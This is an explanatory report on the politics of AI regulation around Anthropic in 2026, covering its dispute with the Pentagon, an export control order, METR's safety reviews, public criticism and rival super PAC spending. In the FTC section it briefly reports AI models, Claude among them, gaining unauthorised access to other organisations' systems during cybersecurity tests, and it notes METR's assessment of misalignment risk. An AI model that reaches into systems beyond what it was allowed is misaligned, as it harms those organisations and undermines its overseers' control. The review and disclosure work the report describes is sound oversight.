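Before Lin stopped the measures in March, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about them. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

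The Washington court was less alarmed and refused to suspend the designation in April. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. The judges did accept that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

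A designation can reduce a company's business more than its legal terms suggest. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors after the September ruling to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The law does not require contractors to go that far, but one with little to gain from Claude may find dropping it simpler than tracking where its staff use it.

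Investors evidently thought Anthropic could bear the loss. It sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A smaller developer with more government customers might not have survived long enough to win in court.

### Who defended Anthropic and who replaced it

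Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case: TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). All except the Software & Information Industry Association had recently opposed Anthropic's position on SB 53 or the freeze on state laws.

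TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argued that the department had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding and skipped the steps Congress requires before making one. The associations' members had a direct interest, because many sell products to the government that contain Claude or were built with its help. For weeks they had been studying social media posts to work out whether they had to rebuild those products. ITI was probably also defending a paying member, since Anthropic did not leave it until September.

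The associations also said that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, a right that trade associations often invoke against laws on social media. CCIA kept up its criticism after Anthropic lost. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the ruling troubling and warned that it created uncertainty for contractors.

In the San Francisco case, 38 people who work at major AI companies filed their own brief. They warned that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who understand the technology best.

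Rival developers were less visible among Anthropic's supporters. When Lin described the damage to the wider industry, she cited the associations and the employees but no competing developer. A company can support a rival through its trade association without being named, which is prudent if it wants federal contracts. This makes it hard to tell which companies quietly supported Anthropic and which did not support it at all.

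OpenAI benefited directly, announcing its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Three days earlier, Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. In his internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater".

The attack on Anthropic therefore united the industry's associations, while competitors remained free to take Anthropic's business. Theory predicts that the rest of an industry will unite to punish a dissenter, but in this case the government punished Anthropic. Associations that had fought the company over regulation defended it because the government could punish any of their members in the same way.

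Their support did not extend to AI policy. In July 2026, three months after the associations' brief, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter in favour of open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it after first abstaining, but Anthropic declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei said he opposed a ban on such models but wanted mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

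### The export control order

On 10 June 2026 Amodei published his essay asking for federal power to stop dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. On 12 June the government stopped two of Anthropic's models.

The order of 12 June was an export control, which the government normally uses to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order required Anthropic to block every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

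Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, as VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* reported. Anthropic's statement indicated that the concern was jailbreaking, in which a user finds a way around a model's safeguards, according to Coleman (2026) in *US Halts Foreign Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 AI Model, Citing Security*. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. The directive had followed an executive order of 2 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

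Several facts suggest that the order was retaliation. It named only Anthropic's models, came two days after an essay that urged the president to go further, and was issued while the government was fighting the company in two courts. But the case for retaliation is much weaker than in the Pentagon dispute. Nobody has produced a hostile post or memo linking the order to Anthropic's views, and a government that wanted to punish speech would have had little reason to relent once the company fixed a technical problem. Jailbreaking is also a real danger in a model that can help with cyberattacks.

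For 18 days, Anthropic lost sales from customers who wanted one of the two models and would not accept an older one. The damage to its reputation as a supplier may have lasted longer, because a business that builds a product on one model now has to consider that the model could become unavailable on a Friday evening. Other developers face the same risk. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

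Sacks and his allies could cite the episode as an argument against regulation, as proof that officials will take a useful product off the market on a vague suspicion. Anthropic could answer that the government evidently has this power already, and that a law with published tests would make its use more predictable than a letter without details does.

### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also investigated Anthropic in 2026. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. Because the inquiry covered both companies, it is poor evidence of a campaign against Anthropic.

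OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July. It found the fourth, which its first search had missed, in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator.

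### The promise to pause

Safety advocates objected instead to a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main voluntary safety plan. The policy had committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. In February 2026, the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promise to do so unilaterally.

The usual argument for dropping such a promise is that a company that pauses alone will fall behind its rivals and do little to reduce the overall risk. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further.

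Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further and said Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety". She had always had a low opinion of the policy, which in her view focused on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do.

Anthropic predicted this kind of retreat when it endorsed SB 53, and five months later it withdrew its own most demanding promise. The withdrawal is better evidence for the law than the endorsement was, but SB 53 did not prevent it because developers can still change their own frameworks.

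In February 2026 Anthropic kept two limits in its dispute with the Pentagon and lost a large customer as a result. That same month it gave up its pause promise, which might have forced it to give up its place at the frontier. Amodei's theory of how the company does good explains the difference. He believes Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards only while it is one of the leaders, so he can accept losing a contract but not falling behind. A critic would answer that this theory justifies giving up any safety measure that slows the company down.

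Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

### METR's reviews

That month Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The first reviews came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and included findings that both Anthropic and its critics could cite.

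In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that there was little risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This reassurance will not last long, since Anthropic is working to remove those limits.

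The October review was small, with METR working only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that predated Amodei's promise. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A second pair of documents followed on 5 November, after METR had received far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It added that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

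This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason for a company that fears a race to withhold such details, though one with something to hide would also give it.

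Some critics reject the arrangement altogether. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that METR shares a building with staff from AI companies, has friends among their employees and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Anthropic's power to withdraw access weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR's criticism shows that it was willing to embarrass Anthropic, but it could not make the company act on that criticism. This is a good argument for the mandatory audits that Wiener removed from SB 53.

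### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Nathan Calvin works for Encode, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, so he was a natural ally of Anthropic. In October 2026, after the company's draft federal bill leaked, he published nine reasons to doubt what kind of company it was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's answer.

Four of Calvin's items concerned Anthropic's scale and speed, such as $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on AI that helps develop AI. Another was Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. He also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker safety document, which sets no binding rules for models it uses internally. If California enforces that document, the law holds Anthropic to a lower standard than its voluntary policy does.

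The remaining three were about politics. Anthropic had told Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as a configuration error rather than a sign of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place". And its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

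Amodei thanked Calvin and conceded that Anthropic could have handled those last three matters better. He called the first four ordinary business for a company at the frontier. He also listed decisions that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the release of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies.

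He put SB 53 first, writing that Anthropic had supported it when doing so was "politically perilous" and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The claim that Anthropic wanted a stronger bill is consistent with its requests at the time, though not with its earlier effort to soften SB 1047.

Mowshowitz, a widely read AI writer who often criticises Anthropic, accepted that these decisions were expensive but thought the company had less choice in some of them than outsiders realised. He also thought that even the best available developer may not be good enough. He doubted that Anthropic's draft bill was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

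### "Not a safe AI company"

The harshest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November.

The central argument is that Anthropic warns that AI capable of improving itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasted this "safety" branding with what it called a reckless attempt to consolidate power. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the group also said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. The signers can ask why Amodei sells shares in a company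 building what he warns about if his warnings are sincere, or accuse him of misleading the public if they are not.

The signers also accuse Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety meant that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills, but someone who agreed with Sacks could read the phrase as the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had lobbied for overly strict rules that shut out competitors.

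This vagueness helps explain the unusual mix of signatories. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the leaders of PauseAI, who want AI development to stop. They also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which depends on open models. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, may have had a commercial interest in signing. Others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and several Nobel laureates and leading mathematicians, had no obvious stake in the dispute.

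Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said they all saw the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Sacks and Gavin Baker had also criticized concentrated power in August. People who share this concern do not necessarily agree on a remedy, and Soares and Verdon would be very unlikely to support the same bill.

The signers describe Anthropic's rivals as racing too, but say they singled out Anthropic because only it presents itself as a safety company and profits from that reputation. This is fair as a complaint about advertising, and it matters to researchers who join Anthropic because they believe the advertising. But criticizing mainly the company that promised most may encourage the others to promise less, because a developer that promises nothing can't be accused of breaking its promises.

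The statement did not visibly hurt the sale of Anthropic's shares, which broke records the next day. Amodei had given Calvin the fullest reply to the statement's argument a month earlier. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful development is possible and its rivals have to match it. His best example is SB 53, which turned voluntary practices into law. The best counterexample is Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, because in that case competition lowered Anthropic's standard instead of raising everyone else's.

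### Anthropic as an ally

Hegseth and the Center for AI Safety objected to different things, and each could be right or wrong regardless of the other. Attacks from both sides therefore don't show that Anthropic holds a sensible middle position, but they do rule out some simple accounts of the company.

A safety organisation attacked Anthropic on the eve of the largest share sale in history, which it would not have done if it were doing the company's marketing. The attack undercuts the claim, suggested by Sriram Krishnan's phrase "AI safety industrial complex", that the safety movement works for Anthropic. Independent researchers who warn about AI can now easily answer anyone who dismisses them as mouthpieces for the company. Groups that accept Anthropic's political donations will find it harder to give the same answer.

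Another criticism is that Anthropic only takes positions that benefit it financially. But refusing Hegseth's demands cost it federal business and gave an opportunity to OpenAI, its closest competitor. That is stronger evidence of sincerity than its support for SB 53, though the dispute was about limits on Anthropic's customers, not on Anthropic itself.

Safety advocates have reason to read each bill before deciding whether to treat Anthropic as an ally. It helped them with SB 53, but a year later it drafted a federal bill that would have overridden many of the state laws they had won. Advocates who relied on Anthropic to judge what was safe enough would have had trouble opposing that draft. Calvin's criticism came partly from people who had worked on the same side as the company.

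Legislators can similarly separate Anthropic's testimony about costs from its opinion on whether a rule is strict enough. Its testimony that it can obey a rule and still grow is useful whether or not the company is safe, because its accounts can confirm the claim. Its opinion on strictness deserves much less weight, and since November 2026 legislators have not been able to assume that Anthropic's endorsement means the safety movement is satisfied.

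## Rival campaign spending in the 2026 elections

The industry's dispute over regulation reached election campaigns on 25 August 2025, two weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. That day, a group of investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a network of political committees with a declared $100 million in funding. A rival network, Public First, followed within months. Both spent most of their money in the 2026 primaries, and more on one Manhattan district than anywhere else.

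### Leading the Future

SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) named the super PAC's founding backers as Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Perplexity, an AI search company. The group planned to target what it considered unnecessary regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). It wanted a single set of national rules in place of state laws.

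Leading the Future's main super PAC gives money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs ads about policy and does not have to name its donors. Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, traces this structure to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which shares a strategist with Leading the Future. Fairshake supported candidates friendly to the industry in both parties and attacked a few critics. It spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major bill the industry wanted, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

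Leading the Future has announced raising much more than it has reported to the Federal Election Commission. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in its filings. The higher figure probably includes pledges and money for the nonprofit.

Its reported receipts had reached $75.8 million by the end of June 2026 (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). This included the $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $12.5 million each by January and $25 million each by June. On these figures, the four of them supplied about $75 million of the total.

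OpenAI itself is not among the reported donors. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans donated personally, and that the company does not direct Leading the Future.

The separation between OpenAI and Leading the Future is not entirely clear. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane advised on setting up the network. It also quotes a message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, listed four entities that funded him and wrote that "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied this, and Leamer may have meant Brockman. Without a record of a payment from OpenAI, the money is best counted as Brockman's.

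### Public First

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the second network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, writes that the network was meant to counter Leading the Future. Its structure is almost the same as Leading the Future's, with Jobs and Democracy PAC supporting Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supporting Republicans, and Public First PAC supporting both.

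The group wants developers to disclose more about their models, tighter controls on chip exports, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Both networks would therefore accept a national standard, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether states may act first.

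Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million donation to Public First Action on 12 February, complaining that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the donation as support for candidates. But when Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million on 21 July, it said neither donation could be used to influence an election.

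This restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements, but the money may still help pay for them indirectly. If Anthropic covers a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend other donors' unrestricted gifts on campaigns. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much campaign spending this makes possible. The group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of that total.

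Amodei's own gift had no such restriction. He gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The table covers company donations up to July 2026 and personal donations up to June.

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Can it pay for campaign advertisements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action | No |
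| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First PAC | Yes |
| Five Anthropic employees | $2.2 million | Public First PAC | Yes |
| OpenAI | None reported | None | Not applicable |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $50 million | Leading the Future | Yes |
| Two OpenAI employees | $205,000 | Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that favours regulation | Yes |

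Anthropic paid for advocacy but not directly for campaigning. OpenAI reported no donations, although its president paid for campaigning. The phrase "OpenAI against Anthropic", which many news reports used, is therefore inaccurate for both companies. Some other companies did put corporate money into elections. Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, and Meta and Google both backed another for California's legislative races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

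### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary usually decides who represents it. Bores, a state assemblyman and an author of the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him before Public First's Democratic arm began to support him with $450,000 in February 2026.

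One of the first advertisements against him was openly about AI, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The tech industry's advertisements elsewhere were often less direct. Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups only occasionally mentioned their industries in their Illinois advertisements.

Leading the Future eventually spent just over $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour regulation spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Pluribus News (2026). About $13 million of this came from Public First. You Can Push Back, a super PAC set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and Dream NYC spent about $2.5 million.

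Sources give three different totals for the race. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also counts the smaller groups that supported Bores. WYSU's figure of more than $29 million counts AI and tech groups more broadly. None includes the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave to support Micah Lasher, his onetime aide.

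Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Neither network got much for its money. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and lost, though Lasher had been the favourite and had his own billionaire backer. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had attacked, but the seat went to another supporter of the same law. The result is not evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, because both leading candidates supported it.

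It is hard to say whether Bores lost because of the attacks. In a close contest, $8 million might have changed the result. But WYSU reported that the advertising mainly seems to have made him better known in a crowded field, so he might have finished further behind if Leading the Future had ignored him.

White told WYSU that a single junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that both networks were trying to send a message to other candidates. Leading the Future targeted the law's best-known author but not its co-sponsor. This supports her view, because the choice makes sense if the group wanted to discourage politicians from leading on the issue.

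Other legislators who watched the race, however, could expect not only an $8 million attack for writing an AI safety law but also $19 million in support. Without that support, the attack would have been a much stronger deterrent. Public First Action also said that it raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, starting just before the vote. Its organisers credited a backlash against the other side's spending. They had an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with their explanation.

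### OpenAI employees who gave to the other side

In August 2026 Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, examined political donations by staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Anthropic's executives and employees supported the same causes, while the OpenAI employees who gave the most backed the side Brockman was spending against.

Two OpenAI employees gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, and one of them gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC. Sixteen employees gave a combined $86,000 directly to Bores, and seventeen gave a combined $93,000 to Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, who was running for Congress in San Francisco. These gifts total $584,000. The Brockmans gave about 43 times as much to Leading the Future.

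More than two-thirds of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. Fearn reports that he told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. At DeepMind, one engineer also gave most of the money, $250,000 of the $320,000 or more that Mission Local found.

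A few dozen donors are not a representative sample of OpenAI's staff, because people who care strongly about AI safety are more likely to donate than colleagues who agree with Brockman or have no opinion. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions".

The filings also leave out some donations. They do not cover gifts to Public First Action, although Carson told CNBC that its donors included OpenAI employees. They also stop at the end of June. Two weeks later, Fearn counted seven current employees and more than $215,000 in donations for Guardrails Alliance alone, because the group had named donors who were not yet in its reports.

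The employees' objections may have had more influence than their donations. Staff challenged Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May, according to Transformer. On 1 June OpenAI said that no outside political group represented its views. The donations also weaken the claim that only Anthropic benefits from talk of AI risk, since the donors work for its closest competitor.

### What the totals count

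Published figures for AI election spending range from $44 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different groups and periods.

| Total | What it covers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $44 million | The two main networks, in House and Senate races | To the end of June 2026 | CNBC |
| More than $50 million | AI super PACs on both sides, including smaller groups | To late June 2026 | Rogelberg |
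| $50.7 million | The two main networks | The primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate contests | The whole election cycle | Stan |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | The whole election cycle | White |

The two largest figures are consistent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency industry's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure close to that, also from White's data.

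Which side spent more depends on the groups included. By CNBC's count, Leading the Future had spent $24 million by the end of June and Public First had spent $20 million. By Rogelberg's count, which includes allies such as Larsen's super PAC, the side that favours regulation spent more, by nearly $28 million to $22 million.

### The November results

Both networks mostly backed winners in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won, and only one had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. But Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that AI groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win anyway. According to Irwin's *What the first AI elections tell us*, early in the season Leading the Future was claiming near-certain winners as its own, while Public First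 took more risks in races that its money might tip.

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By Sledge's count, just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races as of late October. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races. However, more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio's Senate race, so the total is weak evidence of how the AI groups did. The table shows the competitive races in White's account where one of the two AI networks spent money.

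| Race | What the network did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
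| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

The South Carolina figure comes from Stan, while White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout, slightly more than Leading the Future had spent supporting her.

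Leading the Future lost both of its races and Public First got the result it wanted in two of three, but the candidates' party explains most of this. Democrats won both houses of Congress that night, and Republicans lost four of these five races, whichever network was involved. Public First succeeded in Colorado because it opposed a Republican in a Democratic year, and failed in Alabama because it supported one. Wealthy donors with no stake in the dispute over AI rules also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists billionaires who lost their own races.

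Voters were also angry about data centres, a separate issue from model safety, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. In South Carolina, the winner, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements that called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's support may have harmed the opponent by making the label more believable.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. Newsweek does not give the equivalent share for Republicans who kept competitive seats, and without it the figure cannot show whether AI policy contributed to the losses. Republicans in Congress were generally much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so any group of defeated Republicans would probably include many AI supporters.

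Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". They did damage the industry's reputation for political power, and politicians have less reason to fear Leading the Future's money if they expect it to fail in close races. But the results are weak evidence that voters wanted the particular safety laws Public First supports.

### What the split did to the opposition's money

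Anthropic's dissent did not shrink the opposition's election fund, which counts against the prediction that division would do so. Anthropic is not among Leading the Future's reported donors, and the main donors gave more as the dispute went on. Andreessen and Horowitz doubled their contributions in the first half of 2026. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million only because it had spent the rest.

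Kovacevich argues that Anthropic provoked the spending. He told Fortune that if the company had not tried to advance AI safety laws, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." He is not neutral, because his association opposed SB 53 and has Andreessen Horowitz as a member.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 cannot have caused the launch of Leading the Future, because the $100 million network had already launched. Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 in 2024 and Amodei's June 2025 essay against the proposed freeze on state laws are possible causes. But the Senate had voted the freeze down eight weeks before the launch, for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic. Investors had enough reason to start a super PAC without Anthropic, because the vote left them facing state laws with no prospect of a federal override, and Fairshake had just shown them what a super PAC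 could do.

The evidence that Leading the Future provoked its rivals' spending is better than the evidence for the reverse. Public First's founders were responding to Leading the Future, Anthropic cited its opponents' resources when it made its first donation, and Public First Action raised large sums around the time of the Bores primary. The attacks meant to punish Bores helped raise money to defend other legislators.

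The split therefore roughly doubled election spending on AI and made the opposition's spending less effective. It had the same effect, on a much smaller scale, within the industry's workforce, when OpenAI researchers spent money to oppose their company's president.

Leading the Future has also had trouble satisfying its own donors. After OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill requiring outside audits, Build American AI endorsed it too, although another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. Leading the Future kept funding candidates who oppose strict rules. In October 2026, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. The Brockmans had supplied a third of the network's receipts by June. If they came to agree with Altman, the network would therefore lose far more than it ever lost through Anthropic.

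## How other developers' positions changed after SB 53

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53 before California's legislature voted on it. Over the following year, OpenAI moved toward Anthropic's position. In May 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that went further than SB 53, and in September it backed parts of a federal bill. No other developer is known to have moved as far. Andreessen Horowitz and most of the trade associations continued to oppose new state laws.

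In return, OpenAI usually asked states to copy laws that other states had already passed, so that developers would face one set of rules until Congress wrote a national law. In New York and Massachusetts, this meant asking for a weaker bill than the one legislators were considering.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Hochul did not act on it until December. The bill she received was stricter than SB 53. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that the bill covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever its revenue. That would probably have included Safe Superintelligence, the lab of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which trains models but sells nothing. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model if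 their own tests showed that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Investors fought the RAISE Act hardest. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator backed a lobbying campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York. It spent over $100,000 more on digital advertisements against the act and other state bills, Transformer found. The trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also asked Hochul for a veto.

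The large developers were less open about their views. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta, ran advertisements against the bill. Meta's membership does not prove that it approved the advertisements, but they let the bill's critics reach voters without any developer's name on them.

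On 9 December Hochul sent the legislature a replacement for the bill. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), she had crossed out the whole text and substituted language almost identical to SB 53. AI companies and start-ups had been urging her to bring the bill closer to California's law. Most of the industry had declined to support SB 53 three months earlier, but the alternative in New York was stricter, so SB 53 had become useful to companies as an upper limit on regulation.

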